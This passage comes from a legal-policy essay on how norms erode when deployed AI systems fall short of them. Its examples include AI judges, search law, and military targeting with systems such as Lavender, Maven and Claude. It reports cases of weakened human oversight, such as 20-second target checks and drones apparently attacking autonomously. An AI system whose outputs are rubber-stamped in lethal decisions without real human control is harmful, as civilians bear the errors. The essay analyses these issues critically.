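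International law sets similar limits for states. Under Article 23 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can plead force majeure if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes an obligation "materially impossible" to perform. It cannot do so if its own conduct produced the situation, "either alone or in combination with other factors", or if it assumed the risk. The Canadian court held the trawler company to its contract on nearly the same two grounds.

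Article 25 of the United Nations text covers necessity, where a state could perform an obligation but breaks it because that is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. A state that contributed to the situation cannot plead necessity, which matters for armed forces whose choice of fast weapons creates the time pressure they later cite.

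Most deployers are not states, and their duties to the public seldom come from contracts. These doctrines are still a useful comparison, because lawyers dealing with matters as different as fishing charters and relations between states reached much the same limit. Even a successful plea has limited effect. Under the articles on state responsibility, the obligation applies again as soon as the force majeure or necessity ends, and the state may still owe compensation for the loss it caused.

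### The case for changing the norm

Existing norms have faults, and a fair comparison looks at how well people met them. Volokh, who begins with courtroom interpreters, cites a study of medical appointments in which even professional interpreters had an error rate of 25 per cent. A court that insisted on flawless translation from software would be holding it to a standard that human interpreters never met.

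Volokh therefore proposes to judge a system by its results, regardless of how it reaches them. His "Modified John Henry Test", named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill, compares a program with perhaps ten average practitioners on ten tasks. Expert evaluators grade the work without knowing which is the program's, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average person. They grade judicial opinions on whether they are persuasive. The program is compared with the people it would replace, so one meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges. If a program passes and human judges have almost never needed to correct its drafts, Volokh sees little reason not to promote it from drafting opinions to deciding cases.

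Volokh's argument is a good answer to anyone who holds machines to a standard that no person meets. It gives little help to a deployer whose system falls short of the existing norm, because the evaluators apply that norm. A benefits model that misled claimants more often than the average caseworker does would fail, and the argument gives no reason to lower the standard for it.

Systems that pass on average raise harder questions. Suppose driverless cars halved road injuries overall but hit more people who cross away from marked crossings. A legislature could reasonably allow the cars, since keeping them off the road would also lead to deaths. But those pedestrians would face more danger so that everyone else could be safer, and the overall injury figure would not show this.

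Promotion also replaces the review of each decision with a single judgment that the program is generally reliable. Volokh compares this to a law firm making an associate a partner. The comparison is imperfect because a program's blind spot can affect every case in the country, not just one partner's cases. Volokh does take seriously the risk that people will find and exploit such blind spots.

A norm may also serve purposes other than good results. Volokh regards the human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound decisions, and would give them up for a program that produced better ones. His reasoning is convincing for interpreters, whose translations anyone fluent in both languages can check, but less convincing for the duty to give reasons. The claimant whose rent the model misread wants to know what happened in her own case, and a more persuasive letter about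 her savings would make the error harder to find.

Sometimes a clearer rule would protect people better than the standard it replaces. For example, Congress could replace "undue hardship" with a rule that cancels a student loan once the debtor's income has stayed below twice the poverty line for five years. Debtors could tell whether they qualified without a lawyer, and some who would never have gone to court would get relief. Others, such as a debtor with a higher income and enormous medical bills, would lose relief unless the rule kept an exception.

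Dickinson is sceptical of rules written for particular technologies and thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". One reason is that well-organised companies have much to gain from shaping such rules, while everybody else loses only a little each. Dickinson mainly criticises new restrictions, but an industry can shape a new permission in the same way.

### Four tests for a proposed change

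Four questions help to separate justified revision from erosion when someone proposes to change a norm because a system cannot meet it.

1. Could anyone comply? The answer has to take in human staff, other systems, slower operation and not deploying. If a law required every worker to earn more than the average wage, nobody could obey it, and it should go whether or not anyone uses AI. More often, success is possible but uncertain, and then a duty to try can survive. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck. It would be odd to say that the father must draw the jack, but he must certainly pick a card.

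2. Who caused the inability? Fuller described a river that shifts its course and removes twenty acres from somebody's land, leaving the owner a helpless victim of outside forces. Few deployers are in that position. When nobody is directly at fault, Fuller noted, lawyers ask who had the best chance of preventing the harm, and that will often be whoever chose the system and its speed. By then the inability may be real. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot replace them in a week. A court can give it time to rebuild and make it compensate claimants meanwhile, without changing what it owes them.

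3. Is the purpose still served? The fair comparison is between the old norm as people actually kept it and the new one as systems will actually keep it. Comparing the old norm at its best with the new one at its worst would rule out almost any reform, and the reverse would allow almost anything. The comparison should also be made separately for the people whom the norm was there to protect, such as pedestrians or refused claimants.

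4. Who decided, and how openly? Even Volokh thinks that AI judges would generally need a constitutional amendment, with the broad support that this requires, and expects such support to come only after long experience with AI in lesser roles, such as arbitration. Openness is a matter of degree. The Los Angeles traffic code of 1925 was a public ordinance, though car interests had shaped it. A debtor using one of the students' bankruptcy tools, by contrast, might never have known that anyone had replaced the courts' test with the poverty line.

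If a proposal fails either of the first two tests, inability to comply is not a reason to adopt it, though there may be others. For example, Congress could adopt a generous income rule for student loans even though judges can apply the present test. A change that fails the third test is erosion if the limits of a deployed system caused it, even when a legislature makes the change in public. The fourth test is the hardest to apply to small decisions. A legislature can later approve a sensible reading that programmers adopted without authority, but it may never hear of a bad one.

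## How a narrower reading becomes the accepted one

When a programmer builds a tool that replaces "undue hardship" with the poverty line, bankruptcy law does not change, and a judge who has never heard of the tool will keep applying the courts' test. The narrower reading becomes the accepted one only when other people start relying on it. This can happen gradually, without anyone proposing a change that a legislature could debate.

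### Six ways practice becomes the norm

Professional custom, meaning what most members of a trade do, helps set what the law expects of a competent member. If most benefits agencies start sending letters written by a model and a claimant sues one of them for giving poor reasons, its witnesses can truthfully testify that other agencies do the same. Courts usually treat custom as evidence of reasonable care rather than proof, so a judge can still find a whole trade careless. Custom can also raise a norm, since a practitioner who goes without a tool that everyone else uses may look negligent. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss make a related argument that armed forces' routine use of weapons can shape what states consider appropriate.

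People often choose technical standards and default settings for practical reasons, because they need a system to run. The results then become normal, and anyone who wants a different one has to justify it. The programmers who automated a speed limit, for instance, had to decide how many offences to count in one burst of speeding. A vendor that sold a single answer to every police force would in effect define the offence. In Chinese courts, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Regulate AI* (2023), software issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed decision departs significantly from past data. A judge may have good reasons to depart from the pattern, but can avoid the warning by following it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt suggests that even a computer-code version of a statute, with no legal force, could affect how people interpret the official text.

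Regulators' guidance starts as advice on applying a norm to a new product, and cautious people soon treat the advice as the norm. Colorado's rules for lawyers show how such advice could affect lawsuits. According to the text published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), the rules are authoritative and the comments on them are only guides to interpretation. But a lawyer's violation of a rule may be evidence of a breach of the applicable standard of conduct. If a comment narrowed a rule's meaning for AI tools, it could therefore influence a negligence claim even though no court had considered whether the narrower meaning was right.

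A court ruling on one dispute between two parties produces a reading of the law that later courts follow. Crootof points out that small changes of interpretation can add up to a dramatic shift in the law, even when no single case in the chain of precedents deserves a place in a casebook. A company that faces the same claim hundreds of times can influence those precedents by settling the cases it expects to lose and appealing the ones it expects to win.

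Public expectations matter most when a norm refers to them, as American search law does when it protects "reasonable expectations of privacy". What people have grown used to then determines how far the law protects them.

If an agency saves labor by having its caseworkers only sign decisions written by a model, after some years few of them will be able to decide a claim unaided. Crootof cites evidence that pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots were introduced, and there are similar concerns about doctors who rely on diagnostic software. This loss of skill can make an infeasibility argument true even if it was false when a deployer first made it.

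### When the values change too

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), by Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, describes two ways that technology changes law. People usually picture the first, "rule updating", in which a new technology fits the old rules badly and lawmakers write new ones to serve the same values. Dickinson disputes the usual conclusion that fast innovation calls for equally fast lawmaking, but that is still a disagreement about how the law should respond. In the second, "value updating", the technology also changes what people want from the law. The rules then change to reflect the new values, and the new rules make the technology more attractive.

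Their main example is the courtroom. "Equitable justice" relies on discretionary moral judgment, so a judge can look at the individual and show mercy. "Codified justice" puts standardisation first and applies the same procedure to every set of facts. Legal systems have always mixed the two. The federal sentencing guidelines and the tables officials use to award disability benefits are forms of codified justice that predate AI judges.

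AI shifts the mixture toward codified justice because it is cheap, fast and at least looks impartial, and these qualities are central to that kind of justice. The firms that sell it have a reason to draw attention to human judges' biases and inconsistency, and their criticisms will often be correct. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) quotes Helberger's observation that technology companies tend to enter the courts with a "rhetoric of urgency and inevitability". Once people regard consistency as a court's main duty to them, they start to see mercy as a mistake and resist the next system less.

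Re and Solow-Niederman apply this logic to the definition of murder. They imagine AI that delivers substantially accurate results in criminal cases by concentrating on measurable data. Defendants, however, insist on the law's moral requirement that a murderer must have killed with a "malignant heart". A human has to hear that argument, and the hearing increasingly looks like a distracting inefficiency. A straightforward reform would then be to "demoralize the elements of murder" and redefine the crime in terms that a machine can apply. They note that American law has already curtailed both jury nullification, in which jurors acquit despite the evidence, and mercy in sentencing for the sake of codified justice.

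In this scenario, human judges and juries could still apply the old norm, and nobody has to claim otherwise, but people no longer think it is worth the trouble. That makes value updating harder to resist than an argument that the norm is infeasible. To decide whether a new definition of murder still serves the purpose of the old one, people need to remember why the moral element mattered, and by then they may be judging the change by values that the technology encouraged.

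A review of the article on Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes a milder case in football. Video generally settles whether a team has scored, but it is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off. Those decisions have traditionally depended on the referee's sense of what is fair. The reviewer thinks video may push them toward codified justice, but that it is too soon to say whether this is good for the game.

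Re and Solow-Niederman predict value updating but do not measure any change in values. Part of the technical basis for their prediction has also weakened since 2019, because a language model can now take a defendant's moral argument as input. Katz and Zamir found that models told to decide by justice did so and gave legal rules almost no weight. The pressure to remove the moral element now comes more from cost and from the difficulty of checking how a model weighed it.

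The process does not always favour the technology. Hopster and Maas (2023), in *The technology triad*, argue that law, technology and values all shape one another. Their example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which redirected how people's idea of privacy was developing after digital markets had put it under pressure. Re and Solow-Niederman agree that codified justice will not necessarily prevail, but they think legislators will find it hard to protect equitable justice, because advances in technology will soon make an exact rule obsolete, and judges applying a flexible standard will feel the same pull toward codified justice as everybody else.

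### Why code can be harder to change than precedent

Crootof argues that code can be harder to revise than precedent, even though a programmer can change a threshold in a minute and overturning a precedent may take decades. When people translate rules and procedures into algorithms, the rules and procedures gain a new kind of permanence, a problem she calls "technological-legal lock-in". The obstacle is mostly institutional, because officials have bought the system and organised their work around it, and concentrated groups will lobby to keep it. Crootof warns of a "technological deep state" that resists a new administration's policies.

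Precedent changes through ordinary use. Any judge with a suitable case can narrow an old ruling or explain why it doesn't apply, without needing a budget or contract. Judges also change as they have new experiences, and eventually they retire and younger people replace them. An AI system stays the same until someone with the authority and money decides to update it.

Rules built into a system are also easier to miss than a precedent, which people can read and attack. Crootof borrows an example from Lawrence Lessig's work on code as regulation. After 1948, American communities used highways, railway tracks and zoning to reinforce racial segregation without openly regulating it, and people later attributed the result to choice. A judge who has only used one piece of software may likewise come to see its limits as the natural way to decide cases.

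Systems that learn from past decisions also have trouble when a new ruling displaces a whole line of old ones, because adding a single example to the training set has little effect. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, quotes Reuben Binns's remark that in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". Deployers of language models can partly get around this by putting the new ruling in the model's instructions.

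Crootof doubts that giving a human the power to override the system will solve the problem. Designers intend overrides for unusual cases. If society's views change, unfair results will become the usual ones, and a judge would have to override the system routinely. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) raises the related concern that automated judging weakens the law's capacity to help people perceive what matters morally.

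*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reasonably counters that putting adjudication into one or a few AI systems would allow more rigorous evaluation and correction than a human workforce does. An agency can replace a model that all its offices share much faster than it can retrain thousands of caseworkers. That makes correction possible, but someone still needs a reason to do it. As Re and Solow-Niederman point out, developers who promised improvements to win over critics have less incentive to deliver them once the product is in use. Crootof therefore wants enforced requirements for frequent updates, planned obsolescence and a dedicated budget for both. Volokh has proposed replacing AI judges every three years.

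Lock-in can also protect a norm. A society might fix a rule in code to stop later officials from eroding it, which Crootof compares to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. But somebody has to choose the rule, and at present that is often a company with its own interests. Even an elected legislature would be imposing its views on its successors.

### A norm that can only fall

A calculation constructed for this text shows how moderate compromises can add up. Its numbers are invented. A norm demands 100, and a deployed system delivers 70. At each review, officials lower the norm by a fifth of the gap, which may seem firm, since they refuse four-fifths of what the deployer wants. If N is the norm and S is what the system delivers, then whenever N is greater than S:

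new N = N − 0.2 × (N − S)

If the system meets the norm, officials leave it alone.

| Review | System delivers | Norm before | Gap | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 94 |
| 2 | 70 | 94 | 24 | 89.2 |
| 3 | 70 | 89.2 | 19.2 | 85.36 |
| 4 | 95 | 85.36 | none | 85.36 |

Three reviews remove almost half of the original gap. Then the system improves to 95, and nothing in the process raises the norm again. The deployer could let the system decline to 86 without breaching the norm. If officials had kept the norm at 100, the improved system would fall only five points short, and the deployer would still have a reason to improve it.

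The calculation assumes that one number can represent the norm, which is unrealistic for something like reasonable care. It also assumes that officials always concede the same share of the gap, that the system does not improve during the first three reviews, and that officials act only when it falls short. The last assumption stops the norm from recovering. If officials also raised the norm by a fifth of the gap whenever a system exceeded it, the norm would be 87.29 after the fourth review and would approach 95 after later ones. It would still never return to 100, because it would be following the system.

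Other changes would have larger effects. A minimum of 90 would stop the fall at the second review, and an expiry date on the concessions would restore the norm to 100. If officials excused individual breaches, they would never lower the norm. Waiting would also help. If the system had reached 95 before the first review, that review would have lowered the norm only to 99.

### Thermal cameras and "general public use"

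This problem has arisen in American search law. In January 1992, federal agents in a car across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon pointed a thermal camera at it. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. A judge issued a warrant based partly on that evidence, and the agents found more than 100 plants. The courts had to decide whether using the camera was itself a search, which would normally have required a warrant.

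Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the government conducts a search when it violates an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), five justices asked what limits there were on the "power of technology to shrink the realm of guaranteed privacy". They held that police conduct a search if they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by physically intruding. The majority wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, but their holding applied "at least where" the technology was "not in general public use".

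Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, called this condition "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also doubted that the camera met it. Manufacturers had made nearly a thousand of that model and several thousand of its predecessor, and half a dozen national companies would rent one to anyone.

The majority answered that this objection was to the Court's own precedent. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Court had allowed police to look into a fenced backyard from an aircraft at 1,000 feet, reasoning that flights had become routine. The owner lost protection because other people now flew routinely, whether or not anyone had come to think of backyards as less private.

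The norm held in *Kyllo* itself, since the justices ruled against the government. The words "at least" also leave room for a later court to protect homes from common devices. Still, the condition gives police an argument that gets stronger as more people buy the cameras.

### What people expected before and after *Riley*

The *Katz* test has a second weakness, which many judges and scholars have pointed out. If the law protects the privacy that people expect, and those expectations depend on what the law protects, a government could gradually reduce both. The Supreme Court considered an extreme version in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It said that if the government announced on national television that it would enter homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy at home, and judges would then have to ask what expectations people ought to have.

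Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow the law. They used *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously held on 25 June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. The decision surprised lawyers and led the evening news on two national networks. A survey firm recruited a weighted sample of American adults for each of four waves, which took place two weeks before the ruling and a week, a year and two years after it.

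Participants imagined an arrest for either cocaine possession or attempted murder. They considered eight searches of the person's phone, such as reading Facebook messages, and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in a car. For each search, they answered whether the person would reasonably expect it and whether police could do it without a warrant. The physical searches served as a control, because *Riley* concerned only phones. Expectations in the table run from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean people expected more privacy.

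| | Before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Phone searches: expected privacy | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches: share thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches: expected privacy | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Physical searches: share thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

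Expectations about phones rose slightly after the ruling but returned to their earlier level within a year. The rise occurred only among the 40 per cent of participants who said they had heard of the ruling. Answers about physical searches did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that one court ruling, even a famous one, does not shift expectations for long. It is weaker evidence about erosion, because *Riley* expanded privacy. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that a unanimous ruling in favour of the police would have been a stronger test, since it would have contradicted what people already believed. The study also did not measure the effect of living with a technology for years, and someone who ignores a ruling about phones might still get used to a doorbell camera on every house.

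The results suggest that surveys could give courts a steadier guide than sales figures. If people's expectations stay the same while the law changes, surveys can help correct judges who have lost touch with the public. "General public use" doesn't provide this check, because it can increase even if nobody's expectations have changed.

American law also has a second, property-based test that does not depend on expectations, which the Supreme Court revived in *United States v. Jones* (2012). *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) argues that this test depends on physical intrusion, though lower courts are unsure what it means. On that reading, police who physically intrude into a home conduct a search even if its occupants have become used to surveillance. The test does not protect them from a camera across the street.

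## The law of war: proportionality, precautions and human control

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, relies on norms that take judgment to apply. Armed forces must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and officers must decide what those words require, sometimes within minutes. Many armed forces now use AI to find targets, predict civilian casualties and recommend weapons. Officers who use these systems may begin to treat a casualty figure as the meaning of "excessive", a glance at a screen as enough to verify a target, and a single keystroke as enough human control.

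### What the law asks of an attacker

Suppose a commander believes that fighters are storing rockets in a house next to a clinic. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, so the commander has to find out whether the rockets are there. Because a house is normally a civilian building, the commander must presume, in case of doubt, that nobody is using it for military action, under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). A person whose status is in doubt also counts as a civilian.

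The commander must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as watching the house for longer, choosing a smaller bomb or warning people nearby. If civilian harm still seems likely, the principle of proportionality forbids the attack when that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack can therefore be lawful even if it is expected to kill civilians, and no treaty defines "excessive".

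Lawyers usually judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, would have done with the information available at the time. This gives officers a good deal of latitude. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, attributes the latitude partly to soldiers' need for rules that work in very different situations, and partly to states' reluctance to restrict themselves.

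The word "feasible" also leaves room for interpretation. Treaties on conventional weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The law therefore already allows the argument that a precaution was infeasible. A commander who had no time to watch a house before attacking it can argue that watching it was not feasible, and if that is right, the commander has obeyed the law as it stands. By contrast, a benefits agency that cannot give reasons for its decisions has to ask somebody to relax its duty to give them.

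Whether it is right depends on which circumstances people treat as fixed. An officer with one minute left may have no way to check the house. The armed force that set that time limit had many options, including a slower procedure. The law also covers those earlier decisions, because the duty to take precautions applies to the choice of weapons and methods.

### From judgment to casualty figures

Armed forces were quantifying war long before they had AI. In Vietnam, the United States scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores relied on subjective reports and manipulated data, and gave a poor picture of conditions on the ground. Critics later called the underlying mistake, ignoring whatever is hard to measure, the McNamara fallacy, after Defense Secretary Robert McNamara.

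US officials in this period also began to call civilian harm "collateral damage". At first they mainly estimated damage to infrastructure, and later they estimated deaths. In the wars after the September 2001 attacks, analysts used a program nicknamed "Bugsplat" and tables of population density to predict how many civilians a strike might kill. Such estimates often leave out secondary explosions and delayed effects, like the deaths that follow when a hospital loses power.

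The United States also set cut-offs for civilian deaths. If a planned strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the commander needed approval from a higher level. The cut-off was sometimes zero, and it was reportedly thirty for some operations in the Iraq war. It determined who had to approve a strike, not how much harm was lawful. A low cut-off was a safeguard because it brought in senior officers early.

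That distinction is easy to lose in daily use. With a cut-off of thirty, a strike that will probably kill 29 civilians and destroy one parked motorcycle needs no higher approval, although the harm is plainly excessive. Yet an officer must ask a superior to approve a strike that may well be lawful because it would stop a missile attack on a city, if it will probably kill 31. An officer who works with the cut-off every day may come to see 29 deaths as acceptable whatever the target. Psychologists call this pull toward a starting figure anchoring. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018, but they still influence allied forces.

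AI can take quantification further. Vestner describes a computational model of proportionality that gives civilian harm and military advantage numerical weights, then factors in probabilities. Advantages include ground gained, lower enemy morale and the preservation of the attacker's own forces. A program can do the arithmetic, but someone has to choose the weights, including how much ground is worth a civilian's life, and no treaty specifies them.

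Vestner expects fixed levels of statistical certainty to replace the reasonable commander's judgment, because software needs exact parameters. That is less true now that an officer can describe the house, the rockets and the clinic to a language model in words. But an armed force that wants to test its system across thousands of attacks will still be tempted to use numbers.

### The case for a more exact law

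Vestner does not think that this change makes targeting less humane in itself, and the argument for that view is strong. A programmer has to put a figure on how much doubt is acceptable, while a commander can simply report having had no serious doubt. Vestner gives the example of a rule requiring at least 80 per cent certainty that a target is lawful. Any such threshold would have to be at least 50 per cent, because below that the target is more likely to be unlawful than lawful.

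A threshold shows how much error an armed force is prepared to accept. If a system nominated 1,000 houses, each with an 80 per cent chance of being a military objective, about 200 would be civilian buildings. Many real nominations would score higher, which would reduce the errors, but the scores might also overstate the system's accuracy. Either way, lawyers could argue about whether one mistake in five is compatible with a presumption of civilian status, whereas they have no such figure for an individual officer's judgment.

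Vestner also expects allies to share their definitions and procedures, which could produce common standards in a field where states have long preferred to be vague. Exact definitions would probably spread to attacks planned without AI, because applying one set of concepts everywhere is simpler for an armed force.

AI can also make more precautions feasible. Some existing programs repeatedly simulate the effects of different weapons, and others estimate how many civilians are in an area. Researchers have tested software that recognises people who are surrendering. Once an officer can compare the blast of every available bomb in seconds, lack of time no longer excuses failing to do so, and the norm requires more than before even though its wording hasn't changed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin adds that machines do not act out of fear, hatred or revenge. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International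 Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) replies that even a supposedly virtuous machine is only as good as the purposes it serves.

Vestner argues more convincingly that armed forces will adopt numerical thresholds than that these thresholds will protect civilians. In one of Vestner's examples, an armed force might treat a precaution as not feasible if its chance of preventing harm is below 20 per cent and it conflicts sharply with military needs. Such a threshold ignores how many people are at risk. A precaution with a 15 per cent chance of saving forty people saves six on average, while one with a 25 per cent chance of saving four saves one. The rule could reject the first and keep the second. An armed force may also keep its thresholds secret, which would make the law clearer only to its own officers.

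### Time pressure that an attacker creates

In 2025, British forces tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD at a NATO exercise in Estonia. Its backers said it could cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Such speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want AI, but it also leaves less time to check that a target is military and to look for civilians nearby.

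Human Rights Watch accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints. But it argues that an armed force "should not be able to manufacture the very time pressure" that it later uses as an excuse. If commanders choose a method of attack that leaves twenty seconds for verification, they have created the shortage of time themselves. This reasoning about self-created infeasibility closely resembles the courts' answer to the company that chose not to license the *St. Cuthbert*. Human Rights Watch supports its argument with legal scholarship but no court ruling, so a tribunal might still set a different limit.

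Commanders can fairly object that the enemy also determines how much time they have. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Even in a planned attack, a rocket launcher may fire at a town or drive away while analysts are checking the site, so a slower procedure can also lead to civilian deaths. These objections are strongest when delay would be dangerous in the particular case. They are much weaker when an armed force intends to attack a list of people over several weeks, because it can allow more time for each check by attacking fewer people each day or assigning more analysts.

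But people may not use extra time well. Automation bias leads them to defer to a computer's output even when they have reason to doubt it. An analyst who sees only a name and a score can learn little from another ten minutes with them. Useful verification needs other evidence, such as recent images or a second source, and someone with the authority to reject the target.

### What is known about Gaza and Iran

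The most detailed allegations of rushed verification concern Gaza. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to nominate tens of thousands of people whom it suspected of links to Palestinian armed groups. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the report, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each nomination before a strike, often confirming only that the target was male, even though they knew the system misidentified some people. One officer described adding no value beyond that of a rubber stamp.

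The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts independently check whether each target is lawful. Human Rights Watch has separately documented four digital tools that Israeli forces used in Gaza, and concluded that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

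If the officers' account is accurate, longer checks were probably feasible. Checking 30,000 nominations, for example, would take about 167 hours at 20 seconds each and 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could complete the longer checks in 25 days. Intelligence can go out of date in that time, and trained analysts may be scarce in a war. Still, the calculation suggests that the checks would have been brief more because of staffing and priorities than because longer ones were physically impossible.

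The dispute is also about facts, not the meaning of the law. Israel did not defend 20 seconds as enough time to verify a target. It insisted that analysts check every target independently, which affirmed the more demanding norm. If its officers did less, they broke that norm without reducing what it requires.

The United States has been more open about using AI in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command has described using AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions. US forces reportedly used Palantir's targeting system, Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. According to Human Rights Watch, senior officials credit AI with much of the campaign's pace and scale. Some critics have blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

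The worst known error was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its causes are still unclear. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir replied in Outlook India that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience in June that a human makes the final decision, and said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

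If the military's records wrongly listed the school as a military building, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake. If the pace of the campaign kept anyone from checking the records, the choice of method contributed to the deaths. Both explanations could be true, and a human's final approval does not show which applies, because an official can approve a target without having had time to question it.

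### When supervision counts as control

Many governments accept that humans must keep control over the use of force, but they disagree about what control involves. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) argues that armed forces have been deciding this for decades through the weapons they build and use. Its oldest example is air defence systems, which engineers automated from the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left human crews too little time to react. At least 89 states now have air defence systems of some kind.

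Automation has turned the operators of air defence systems into supervisors, who have little to do for long periods and then a few seconds to decide. In the French Crotale system, for example, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has limited time to override its choice of sensor. Operators often cannot follow how the software has classified an aircraft, and they have no independent view of the sky to check the classification. Bode's evidence includes the destruction of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

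During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (Huelss, 2019) quotes the official inquiry, which found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and "to trust the Patriot system". The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Its training had covered generic threats but not conditions in Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. Investigators cleared the crew of wrongdoing because it had followed procedure, and armed forces kept using the Patriot.

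Huelss concludes that a "procedural norm" has emerged, meaning a standard of acceptable conduct that comes from routine practice instead of public debate. Bode and Huelss call the wider process "silent norm-making". They distinguish it from customary international law, which requires a general practice that states accept as law. The practices they describe do not yet meet that requirement, but they can still shape what officers and diplomats regard as normal.

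The Patriot case supports this argument only in part. The inquiry excused the crew without deciding whether a minute's supervision of a poorly understood system is adequate control. It also criticised the training, which suggests that the investigators did not find everything about the procedure acceptable. Better evidence for Huelss is that the incident led to no general challenge to this kind of automation. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame a crew for a design failure. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

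Missile defence also has a good reason for limited human control, because a crew that studied every incoming missile might be killed before it finished, and the system is usually protecting people from a weapon. This reasoning does not extend to loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target and explode. The anti-personnel models Bode examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The operator may not know at launch exactly what the drone will hit, and the surroundings may change before it strikes.

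Manufacturers of these drones usually describe an operator as in the loop or "on" it, meaning that the operator supervises and can intervene. But many of the drones appear able to attack without a person's approval. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used one of them, the Turkish Kargu-2, autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions, though earlier advertising had promoted an autonomous mode. Neither statement establishes what happened in Libya. The dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to know what control anyone exercised, which makes it difficult to examine any standard based on existing practice.

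### Applying the four tests

The tests for separating justified revision from erosion give different answers for different uses of the same technology.

| Narrower reading | Could anyone meet the fuller norm? | Who caused the inability? | Is the purpose still served? | Who decided, and how openly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm below a set number is not excessive | Yes, officers can weigh each target | Nobody is unable | Only if someone also considers the target's importance | Military planners, often in secret |
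| A few seconds are enough to verify a planned target | Usually, with more analysts or fewer attacks | Mostly the attacker | Unlikely, if analysts see only the system's output | Commanders and officials who buy the systems |
| Approval within a minute is human control | Often not against incoming missiles; usually yes in planned attacks | The enemy in missile defence; the attacker elsewhere | Plausibly in missile defence | Designers and users, over decades |

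On this assessment, missile defence is the strongest case for lighter human control, although no legislature or treaty conference clearly chose to allow it. An openly agreed rule could permit lighter control for missile defence and require stricter control for attacks on people. Without such a rule, officials can defend any new system by citing air defence as proof that supervised automation has been acceptable for decades.

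Tired and frightened soldiers also misidentify targets, so AI might still do better on the third test. But the comparison must include total harm as well as harm per attack. If AI halved the civilian deaths in each attack but allowed three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Human Rights Watch warns that civilian protection is gradually declining. This is a serious risk, but the organization gives no figures of this kind for Gaza or Iran, so it has not shown how large the risk is.

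### The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of governmental experts spent the three years to September 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December 2025, covers lethal weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Systems like Maven would fall outside it as long as a person approves each attack.

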